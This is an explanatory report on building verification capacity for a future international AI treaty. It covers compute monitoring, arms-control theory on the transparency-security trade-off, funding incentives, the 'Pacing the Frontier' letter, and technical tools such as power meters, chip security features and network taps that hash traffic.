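# Building the means to verify an AI treaty before there is a treaty

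## AI agreements, verification and roadmaps

An international AI agreement would be a set of rules that governments jointly accept about how they, and the companies on their territory, develop and use artificial intelligence. Proposals differ considerably in what they would restrict, but many assume that rival states will hold back only if each can check that the others are holding back too. This checking is called verification. The methods for verifying an AI agreement are still immature, and few governments or funders will pay to improve them while no agreement requires them.

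As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The nearest recent steps fall well short of one. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), nine governments and nine companies promised common evaluation methods and incident reporting. The same month, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had reached a deal on human involvement in military decisions.

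### What an agreement might limit

The most familiar proposal is a limit on training above a certain size. Training produces a model by using many chips to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. The size of a training run is the amount of arithmetic it takes, so a treaty could forbid runs above some figure or merely require notice of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes the milder version, which would exempt small runs. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access.

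A second kind of rule would restrict the use of AI to automate AI research. Developers already use their models to write software and analyse experiments, and the worry is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each generation of models builds the next faster than people can follow. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested one such rule for legislation. His outline of 30 November 2026 includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successors, according to the Common Dreams article *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. This would be hard to check, because the same model on the same chips might be fixing a bug for a customer or for the team that trains the next model, and the two jobs can look nearly identical from outside.

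The rule could also apply to release, forbidding developers to deploy a model before it is tested. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier models. To verify compliance, the outside party would need the test results and some assurance that the released model is the one that passed.

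### Why compute is the usual thing to monitor

Ideally, a monitor would look inside a model to see what it can do. The UN board considers available techniques inadequate for that, and notes that even developers struggle to establish many properties of their own models. So most proposals rely on a cruder measure, the computing power of AI chips, or "compute".

The board gives several reasons for the choice. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a million-fold. The chips are usually in large data centres that are hard to hide. Governments can count or withhold chips because they are physical objects, unlike algorithms and datasets, which anyone can copy. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a monitoring scheme needs the cooperation of relatively few firms.

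Chip counts can miss computing power because smugglers move chips and developers can rent machines in countries outside the scheme. More basically, even a complete count shows only the most a state could have done with its chips, not what it did.

### Two states and a list of data centres

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that a listed set of data centres will only run existing models, not train new ones. Running a model, or inference, means giving it an input and getting an answer while its weights stay fixed, whereas training changes the weights. The same chips can do both, so a data centre that serves chatbot users one day could be training a new model the next.

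Verification here means checking that the other party keeps to the agreed rule, using methods that a distrustful party can rely on. Each state has two roles. State A is the prover when it declares what its listed data centres are doing, and state B is the verifier when it checks the declaration; then they swap. B gives little weight to A's own word or to a report from a company that A regulates.

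To be satisfied, B would have to establish four things about A:

1. *The chips.* How many AI chips does each listed site hold, and do any arrive or leave without notice?
2. *The models.* Are they the ones that existed on the day of signing? Otherwise A could train a newer model elsewhere and slip it in. B needs some kind of fingerprint of each permitted model. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a cryptographic technique that identifies data securely without revealing any of it.
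3. *The work.* Are the chips only running those models? A large training run usually has thousands of chips exchanging a lot of data in step as they update the weights, and inference tends to need less of that traffic. But a cheating state would try to disguise one as the other, or would report busy chips as idle.
4. *Everywhere else.* Is A training at sites that are not on the list? Strictly, A breaks no rule by doing so. B will still want to know, because restraint at the listed sites is worth little if A has moved the work down the road.

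Even if all four questions are answered, the rule has a gap. Some current training methods have a model produce many attempted answers and then adjust its weights to favour the better ones. The first step is ordinary inference, so A could legally generate the answers at a listed site and send them to an unlisted one for the second step. Negotiators would have to decide whether "only running" a model includes generating answers for use in training.

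Some of B's information could come from national technical means, the arms-control term for ways of monitoring another state without its cooperation, such as satellites and signals intelligence. These suit the fourth question and part of the first, since a big data centre is a conspicuous building with a heavy power supply and cooling plant. They help much less with the second and third, because a satellite picture of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing.

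For that, B, the verifier, probably needs on-site inspections. Its staff would visit the facilities of A, the prover, where they could count chips, trace cables and perhaps install measuring devices. Unlike satellite imaging, a visit needs A's permission, so the agreement has to specify who may enter, when, and what they may touch.

A has good reasons to hesitate. The listed buildings hold valuable model weights and other people's data, and an inspector who sees enough to catch illicit training may also learn secrets and report them back home. This problem is called the transparency-security trade-off. The UN board warns that even basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. Harack proposes relying less on human observers, who remember whatever they see, and more on code that both sides can read in advance and that passes on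 only the agreed result.

The rule in the example is one of the easier ones to verify, since the board lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things a verifier could check today or in the near future. But A and B are the most difficult kind of parties. According to the board, hardware used between geopolitical rivals would need much better protection against tampering, and Harack doubts that today's commercial versions would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China.

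### How a roadmap reaches "verification must exist first"

A roadmap is a plan that works back from a desired outcome to the steps that must come before it. Here, the outcome is that A and B have signed their agreement and are keeping to it.

By signing, A would give up the use of its listed data centres for training. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that holding back makes sense for a state only when it can be sufficiently confident that its rival is bound as well. A therefore needs this confidence before it signs. Since A and B do not trust each other, the confidence has to come from verification, which requires tested tools, trained people, institutions to run the inspections, and rights of access. Together, these make up verification capacity. A's engineers, for example, will not let B's equipment into the building until they have confirmed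 for themselves that it measures what B claims and leaks nothing else.

The UN board expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and install, and Harack likewise allows a few years for a complete system. Funding therefore has to start well before a political window, a period in which governments are willing to negotiate seriously. Suppose the window opens in January 2030 and the lead time, from serious funding to tools ready for use under a treaty, is three years (both figures are invented). Funding must then begin by January 2027. If it starts only when the window opens, the tools arrive in January 2033, by which time the governments may have lost interest or signed something they cannot check.

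These premises support a weaker conclusion than "verification must exist first." Wagman's condition is *sufficient* confidence, and how much is sufficient depends on what a party could gain by cheating before anyone noticed. B might settle for satellite monitoring and a few site visits if a small secret training run would give A little advantage, but might refuse even a system that catches nine cheats in ten if the same run could give A a decisive lead. The UN board itself recommends starting incrementally, with self-reporting and tamper-resistant records while better hardware is developed. A roadmap can therefore put the steps in order only after it specifies which rule is to be verified and how much undetected cheating the parties could tolerate.

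Roadmaps also differ on the order of steps. *AI 2040: Plan A*, an earlier proposal by members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think it may be better to start with domestic rules and then extend them abroad.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

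On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that supported preparing verification tools early. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,386 later. The signatories include Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

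Support for the letter varied by company. In a launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta; 267 of the total were anonymous. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, relays a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn workforce figures, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed by that evening. The signatories were a small minority of employees but included many senior people. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. According to The Next Web, in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked his rivals' talk of doom the same day.

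The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society may need the option to gain time. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories ask only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

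The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they do not want a pause but do want the option to slow down later. The statement does not contain the words "treaty" or "verification", but some signatories used those words or similar ones. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that the world should start building the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination" now, though it might never have to use that capacity.

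Critics replied at once. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. That is a fair question about a unilateral slowdown, but the signatories asked for an international effort, and his concern is more or less why verification is needed. Steven Sinofsky, formerly of Microsoft, said the companies could just stop. The signatories cite competitive pressure, an argument that is more persuasive from an engineer than from a chief executive who helps set the pace. Others suspected that large firms wanted rules that would keep smaller ones out, though nobody has proved this.

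Amodei (2026) has since gone further than the letter, arguing in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models. What pacing would involve in practice is less clear. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability, which could include a full stop. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knows how to carry it out, and warned that unless someone works out the mechanisms now, policymakers will later turn to a flawed version.

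## Why governments and funders wait for each other

States wait for verification tools before they sign an AI agreement, and funders wait for an agreement before they pay for the tools. No agreement could come about if both always waited, but each waits only under certain conditions, which simple arithmetic helps to identify.

### When a state would sign

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study based partly on 18 expert interviews, attributes the first half of the circle to the strategic disadvantage of holding back alone, much as Wagman does. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, goes too far when it claims that rivals could not agree on nuclear limits until somebody had built the technology to count warheads and measure enriched uranium. Governments have signed some arms treaties with no verification at all.

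A toy formula can show how much checking a particular deal needs. Suppose that a state signs if

B − q(1 − d)L − s > 0

where the letters stand for these quantities (so B is not a state here):

- B is what the state gains if both sides hold back.
- q is the chance that the rival cheats.
- d is the chance of detecting the cheating in time to respond.
- L is the loss if the cheating goes undetected.
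- s is the cost of the secrets that the state exposes by letting the other side inspect it.

The middle term is the expected loss from undetected cheating. Suppose B = 10 and L = 100, so that the loss from being secretly cheated is ten times the value of mutual restraint. All the numbers here are invented, and only their proportions matter. With q = 0.3 and s = 2, d must exceed about 73%. If s rises to 6, d must exceed about 87%. If s stays at 2 but q halves to 0.15, d only has to exceed about 47%.

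Better verification instruments are only one way to make a deal acceptable. A state can accept much cruder inspection if it trusts its rival a little more or sees that the rival has less to gain by cheating.

The formula holds q fixed, which is unrealistic because a rival is less willing to cheat when it is more likely to be caught. If its willingness falls in proportion to its chance of escaping detection, so that q = 0.3(1 − d), the threshold drops from 73% to about 48%. In this respect, the formula overstates how well the tools must work.

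In another respect it is too lenient, because detecting a violation is useful only if the government then acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and so keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If a government responds to only half of the violations it finds, an instrument that catches 90% of them is worth no more than one that catches 45% for a government that always responds, and 45% is below all three thresholds above.

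### The transparency-security trade-off

The formula also treats d and s as if a state could choose them separately. Usually it cannot, because better access exposes more secrets.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds its theory around this problem. It starts from the puzzle of why rivals arm when they could negotiate. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of everything it produced. Yet two rivals who arm against each other often end up with roughly the settlement they could have negotiated at the start without spending the money.

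Coe and Vaynman think states fail to agree on arms control partly because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how best to attack the base. Without this risk, a state that wanted to prove its honesty could open its territory. With enough access, the other side would see any cheating at once and would not need to trust anyone. In their view, each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

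They build a model in which one state might arm and the other monitors it. A deal has to satisfy two requirements. The transparency requirement sets a floor under monitoring, which must be good enough that secret arming does not pay. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, their condition is

[p + t(1 − p)]R ≥ pG − k

Here p is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and t is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for compliance, which the state forfeits if it gets caught. G is how much better off the state would be after succeeding than after being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what the cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. (The left side includes p because, in the model, a successful attempt becomes public too.) The floor rises when a state can arm quickly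 and when the new weapon would be decisive. It is lower for a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons than for a limit of zero, since a few hidden warheads matter much less to a state that openly keeps a hundred. By the same reasoning, a cap on the size of training runs might need less monitoring than a complete ban on training, if cheating on the cap would bring a smaller advantage.

Under the security requirement, the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the deal. The toy formula leaves this out because s counts only what the inspected state loses. In Coe and Vaynman's model, exposed secrets also give the inspector a reason to leave the deal and use them. The inspected state foresees this and refuses inspection.

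If the ceiling is below the floor, no level of monitoring supports a deal. If monitoring exposed nothing of military value, there would be no ceiling, and some level of imperfect monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

The toy formula can show how a deal fails at every level of inspection. Keep B = 10, L = 100 and q = 0.3, and suppose that two states are choosing between these arrangements:

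| Monitoring | d | Expected loss from missed cheating | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 50% | 15 | 0 | −5 |
| Visits to a few agreed sites | 80% | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 95% | 1.5 | 12 | −3.5 |
| Visits to a few agreed sites, using instruments that hide unrelated secrets | 80% | 6 | 1 | +3 |

In the first three rows, the states do not sign. More access helps up to a point and then makes matters worse. The arrangement in the last row catches no more cheating than the one in the second row, but it exposes less, so the states sign.

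Something similar happened in the talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, the Americans proposed access to just one production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both sides understood that some violations could go undetected.

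A better instrument was only part of the change. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviet political leadership also decided that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence, and that exposure would embarrass the army without weakening it. So s depends partly on what leaders believe, and it can fall when they stop believing their generals.

Iraq in the 1990s is the grimmest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspectors, above all at his palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. An inspector who established that the office had no weapons to hide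 would also have learned how to get past Saddam's guards. Washington mostly read the obstruction as proof of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this trade-off, the inspections would have reassured Washington and the 2003 war would not have happened. Nobody can test that, but the record of which sites Iraq obstructed fits their explanation well.

A government may resist inspection to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of land and air forces because inspectors would have found how little it had in stock, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, would then have seen that the guarantee was worth little. A country that has fallen behind in AI, or whose chips work less well than it claims, might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

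The arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which suggests that the trade-off is common. Evidence from three settings cannot show that the trade-off was the main obstacle in every failed negotiation.

### How severe the trade-off is for AI

By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, AI is a mixed case. The trade-off is worse when the restricted technology is quick to produce, spread over many sites or hard to tell from its civilian counterpart, and a training run looks much like any other use of the same chips. The trade-off is milder when the inspected site holds few other secrets. A commercial data centre that serves chatbot users holds fewer military secrets than a missile factory, though that may change if the armed forces rent part of it.

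In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues identify three factors that affect how severe the trade-off is. The first is how sensitive the exposed information is. The second is how specific the check is, since a method that revealed only whether the state was complying might involve no trade-off at all. The third is what the other side's spies already know. If they have already learned everything an inspection might accidentally reveal, the inspected state loses nothing more by allowing it. This reasoning is sound, but it offers limited comfort to a government, which seldom knows exactly what its rival has stolen.

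The main example is the location of chips. A verifier would want to visit each data centre and check that every chip is where its owner says it is. Most companies could tolerate this, but an army that depended on those chips would be handing over a list of targets. Harack and colleagues suggest sealing chips into monitored containers that the owner could then move to undisclosed places, so that inspectors would know what the chips were doing but not where they were. They also advise states to keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment now, so that future inspections will expose less.

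AI verification also involves negative claims, which require more access to check. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it has no hidden team working on a forbidden one, it may have to show inspectors a great deal, including things unrelated to the agreement. The limited supply of chips makes this easier, because the more of a country's computing power the verifier can account for, the less remains for a secret project. But there may still be chips the verifier doesn't know about.

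Coe and Vaynman name three things that could ease the trade-off. A third party could inspect and report only whether the state was complying, if both sides trusted it and neither could infiltrate it, as the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Better satellites and sensors could reduce the need for visits. Open societies are also easier to monitor from outside, which helps more with monitoring the United States than with monitoring China.

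Better technology does not always help. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that progress on one problem in AI verification can make another worse. AI that is better at spotting violations in monitoring data is also better at working out secrets from it. A record of a data centre's power use that reveals little this year might reveal a good deal when analysed with next year's models. Limiting what the monitors collect leaves some doubt about compliance, and opponents at home can use that doubt to demand more access. If this is right, s is hard to estimate when a state signs, and the state may reasonably assume the worst.

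### Who would pay

The second half of the circle is funding. Suppose a programme to develop verification tools costs $200 million. A potential funder thinks there is a 10% chance of serious negotiations, and that having the tools ready would make those negotiations 20 percentage points more likely to succeed. The programme then raises the chance of an agreement by 2 percentage points (10% of 20), so it is worth funding if the funder values an agreement at more than $10 billion.

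Most of the benefit of a safer world goes to people who didn't pay for it. If the payer captures 1% of the benefit, the agreement has to be worth $1 trillion in total before the payer comes out ahead. (Both numbers are invented.) A company or a small country would therefore decline to fund a programme that the world as a whole should want.

The same arithmetic is much less discouraging for a great power. The United States would capture far more than 1% of the benefit of avoiding a dangerous race with China, and even $1 trillion is only a little over a third of the world's military spending in 2016. A philanthropist who counts everyone's benefit as a reason to give does not face the 1% problem. So the split between private cost and public benefit explains why companies hold back, but it does not fully explain why governments do.

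The estimated chance of negotiations probably explains more. If it is 1% instead of 10%, the agreement has to be worth $100 billion to the payer to justify the spending. The estimate is low partly because the verification tools do not exist. A funder that keeps its money because current diplomacy shows no prospect of a treaty overlooks that funding the tools might improve that prospect.

Governments also have an incentive to let someone else pay, because paying for verification tools brings unusually little reward. A country can keep a new missile to itself, but a verification device is useless unless the rival can take it apart and confirm that it has not been rigged. The rival therefore gets the benefit of the research for free.

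Engineers cannot finish a tool until somebody specifies the rule it will check, and diplomats hesitate to propose rules that nobody knows how to check. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the American government involved in the research partly because officials could say which checks an international agreement would require. It concedes that American involvement might make other governments trust the results less, but thinks speed matters more.

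The Institute considers the technology too far from commercial use for companies to develop it without outside help. Some customers may eventually pay for it. For example, a business that rents an AI model might want proof that the supplier ran the model it promised and not a cheaper one. If this market grew large, companies would develop verification tools without a treaty, and funders would have much less reason to wait for governments. But commercial tools would not have to withstand a foreign intelligence service, so they would still need further work before two rival powers could use them.

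As a result, the field is very small. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress wrote that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world worked on technical AI verification. No organisation had a mandate to ensure that the tools could be deployed if governments suddenly needed them. Small groups also struggle to afford equipment. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes perhaps tens of millions.

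In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed how to prepare verification for future AI agreements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, initiated the workshop. Cankaya calls verification "an orphaned problem" because plenty of influential people had noticed it, but nobody had brought them together to agree on the next steps and who would take them. A lack of talent and money was also holding the field back. The participants found that small demonstrations using off-the-shelf parts could come close to representing what a treaty would need, so much useful work could begin before anyone bought a $3 million server rack.

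Funding alone may not be enough to staff an AI inspectorate. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, puts the pay of inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors mostly come from fields with fewer private-sector alternatives, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspected.

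### Would tools change leaders' minds?

The argument so far depends on governments wanting an agreement and lacking only the means to check it. The participants in Berkeley were not sure of this. Cankaya reports that they had no clear consensus on how much a tested, ready-to-use system would change public debate or political leaders' decisions.

Many people who favour racing ahead also think the race is reckless. They defend it by saying that the other country will not stop, and verification would answer that argument directly. But governments currently seem to believe that the rewards of moving fast outweigh the risks, and being able to check on a rival is unlikely to change their minds on its own.

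In the signing formula, the optimists think B is already large and a low d is the obstacle, while the pessimists think B is small. If the pessimists are right, better tools won't help. With B = 1 and s = 2, the result is negative even when d is 100% and every cheat is caught.

Friedman develops the pessimists' case in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, which criticizes the US-China agreement with extensive verification in *AI 2040: Plan A*. He argues that monitoring can help establish whether a state has broken an obligation, but cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting that obligation as its leaders, technology and relative power change. He points out that *Plan A* itself gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

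Friedman's more basic complaint is that sharing a fear does not mean the two countries can agree on terms. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. These terms might persuade Beijing to sign, but they are also the ones Washington is least likely to concede. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment backed by inspections. If the two countries cannot agree on how to divide the gains, there will be no agreement to verify. He also doubts that verification can ever work without trust, since each side would still have to trust the original declarations of computing power, the monitoring equipment, and whoever settled disputes about the evidence.

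This seems to contradict Coe and Vaynman, in whose model states always reach a deal when monitoring exposes no secrets. The difference arises because their model treats building weapons as a pure cost and lets the two states divide whatever they are quarrelling over in any proportion, so some bargain always leaves both better off. AI does not fit this very well, because training a better model is expensive but may also produce new medicines and a great deal of income, and a state that agrees to hold back gives some of that up. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge a similar gap in a footnote. The powers of the 1930s could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, and such a ban might have been easy to check without inspectors, but it would have sacrificed the economic benefits of lorries and tractors. Their model leaves out such losses, which could be the largest consideration for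 a state deciding whether to limit AI.

Friedman's objection is therefore serious, but he applies it more strongly to Plan A than to agreements in general. He thinks several narrower arrangements could be worthwhile, including advance notifications, managed access to declared civilian data centres and common tests for specific catastrophic capabilities. Each of these needs some checking, and he calls research on verification a sensible investment.

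The record of past treaties gives the pessimists some support. AMC Insights (2026) scored arms control agreements on the strength of their verification. The highest scores went to START I (58.69) and New START (56.84), which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, and to the INF Treaty (53.74). AMC Insights attributes these scores not just to the danger of the weapons but also to political symmetry, because Washington and Moscow had equal incentive and ability to demand strict checks from each other. This suggests that politics determines how much verification a treaty gets. However, the scores measure only what negotiators wrote into agreements, so they can't show which agreements failed for lack of adequate tools.

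Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, offers a way to reconcile the two positions. She has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and argues that political upheaval inside a country makes agreements with it more likely because its rivals become less sure of what it wants. Rivals who had assumed it would cheat begin to think that cooperation might work. They become willing to gamble on an agreement, but only with a high level of monitoring, because they still half expect the other side to cheat. In the signing formula, with B = 10, L = 100 and s = 2, a q of 0.5 requires a d of more than 84%.

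If Vaynman is right, political change creates the opportunity and the demand for strong verification at about the same time. Another article in War on the Rocks concludes from a broad range of past cases that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as in better ones. The opportunity could therefore come before relations improve, and a government with no tools ready might miss it.

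Cankaya gives essentially this reply to the pessimists. He argues that if leaders came to agree that AI posed extreme risks, and had little time to act, research already done could be decisive. He does not claim that tools would change the minds of leaders who want to race. Harack and colleagues likewise say that their optimistic findings about verification depend on political will.

Leaders who wanted an agreement but had no good verification tools might still reach one, but the Institute for Progress thinks they would have to fall back on intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or closing data centres. A government worried about one dangerous kind of research might then have to agree to stop nearly everything, because that is easier to check. The Institute warns that "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it. A lack of tools may therefore prevent an agreement,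 or lead to one that is more fragile or blunter than anybody wanted.

The disagreement in Berkeley also affects how much an agreement must be worth to justify funding the research. The $10 billion threshold assumed, as the pessimists believe, that tools do not make negotiations more likely. If tools instead raised the chance of negotiations from 10% to 15%, and the chance of success once talks began from 30% to 50%, the overall chance of an agreement would rise from 3% to 7.5%. Spending $200 million would then be justified if an agreement were worth about $4.4 billion to the payer. A funder who agrees with the pessimists on this point would need an agreement to be worth $10 billion, but could still consider the research worthwhile.

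Cankaya's reply holds only if both sides have people who understand the tools. He reports that mainland China has a small but growing AI safety community and essentially no community working on treaty verification. If both governments turned to their experts tomorrow, the Americans would have a few dozen people to call, and the Chinese might have almost none.

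## What the verification tools can do now and how long the rest would take

A few dozen people work on verifying AI treaties, and the tools vary widely in how ready they are. A government could interview staff and protect whistleblowers almost at once. Devices that meter power or record network traffic exist as parts and prototypes, and two small pilots are under way. AI chips with built-in security features that both Washington and Beijing would trust exist mostly on paper.

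The most useful overview of the options is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research institute, and four colleagues. It had not been formally peer reviewed. The paper covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, and it gives the verifier two tasks. The first is to check the work that the prover declares, by confirming that a model was produced as claimed and has the properties the rule requires. The second is to check that there is no undeclared work, whether on spare chips at known data centres or at hidden sites.

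Baker and colleagues describe six approaches: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors that measure things such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that states could circumvent the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. The other three could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

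### Metering power and other signals

A power meter on a rack of servers measures how much electricity the chips draw, and from that an analyst can estimate how hard they worked. This could expose a site that reports busy chips as idle. The readings do not show which model the chips ran or for whom, so a prover reveals little by allowing the meter.

Meters may also help to tell training from inference, especially when combined with measurements of network traffic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone if built under present conditions, suggests giving verifiers temporary access to sample workloads in its *Summary* of an earlier technical report. The verifiers could learn which patterns go with harmless work and then monitor from outside. MIRI admits that such indirect methods are hard to make robust against a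 determined cheat, and that doing so will get harder as developers learn to train more efficiently and across scattered sites.

The verifier can also work out how much power the declared jobs should have needed in total and compare that with the meter reading. This requires knowing how efficiently a given job could have run on given machines, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Someone also still has to design suitable sensors or find existing ones that would work.

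Totals of this kind may not be enough. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that knowing a model's total training computation, or the split between training and inference, is not enough to tell whether a state is using approved models for approved purposes. The UN board was more hopeful about checking the split. These views are compatible, because a meter could help check compliance with a crude rule about how much training happens and still be nearly useless for checking a rule about what a model may do.

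### Security features inside the chips

A chip could also provide information about itself, and some of the security features for this are already common. They include secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with unapproved software, and confidential computing, which shields data from the machine's owner while the chip works on it. Chips with these features can issue a signed statement that they have loaded a particular model. The verifier can then check the model's fingerprint against the permitted list without seeing the weights. A chip can also give its rough location by answering signals from several known servers, because the delays depend on distance.

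Baker and colleagues think that chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any approach. But the verifier has to trust the chip, its manufacturer and everyone who has handled it since. MIRI says that current chips were not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from faking a chip's location. Baker and colleagues name other unsolved problems, including confirming that a finished chip matches its published design, producing open and heavily vetted security designs, and getting those designs into the leading AI chips. Owners might have to replace the insecure chips they already have.

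Cankaya would largely give up on processors that two rival powers both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics, he writes, and have failed at anything beyond extremely simple circuits. An AI chip is far more complicated. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip in a secure enclosure and could be built in or retrofitted. One of its worked examples is counting the total arithmetic that several chips perform together, which is what a cap on training would limit. MIRI thinks a monitoring processor could be easier to secure than the AI chip because it has much less to do.

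### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Participants at the Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on a design that doesn't require trusting either side's chips. In Cankaya's published outline, the prover declares its workloads, and the verifier checks them with devices retrofitted to the data centre and a separate cluster that lets very little information out. He has since worked out a version in detail.

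*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data. By handing over the hashes, the prover commits itself to a record of the traffic without revealing its contents.

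Cankaya follows a single chatbot request through the system:

1. The request enters the monitored servers and the answer goes back out. The tap handles both as part of an undifferentiated stream of bytes.
2. The tap hashes the stream in pieces and sends out only the hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover and the verifier identical copies, which both store. The prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has leaked nothing else.
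3. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of claims about which hashes belong to which jobs.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The prover enters the data into a sealed cluster inside its own facility. If the data is missing or does not produce the right hash, the prover has failed the check.
5. Each side has its own computer in the sealed cluster. Both computers check the data against the hashes and the manifest, re-run the declared job, and compare the result with the recorded output. They also screen the job against the rules.
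6. If the two computers agree, the result goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it may contain no more than the hashes that the verifier asked about. If the computers disagree, nothing leaves the cluster and an investigation begins.

The contents of the request therefore never leave the prover's building. Both sides have to inspect and trust only simple components, such as fibre splitters, which are just glass touching glass, and one-way optical links. But the design depends on physical security. Cameras, sensors and possibly guards have to ensure that nobody rewires the taps or adds a connection that bypasses them.

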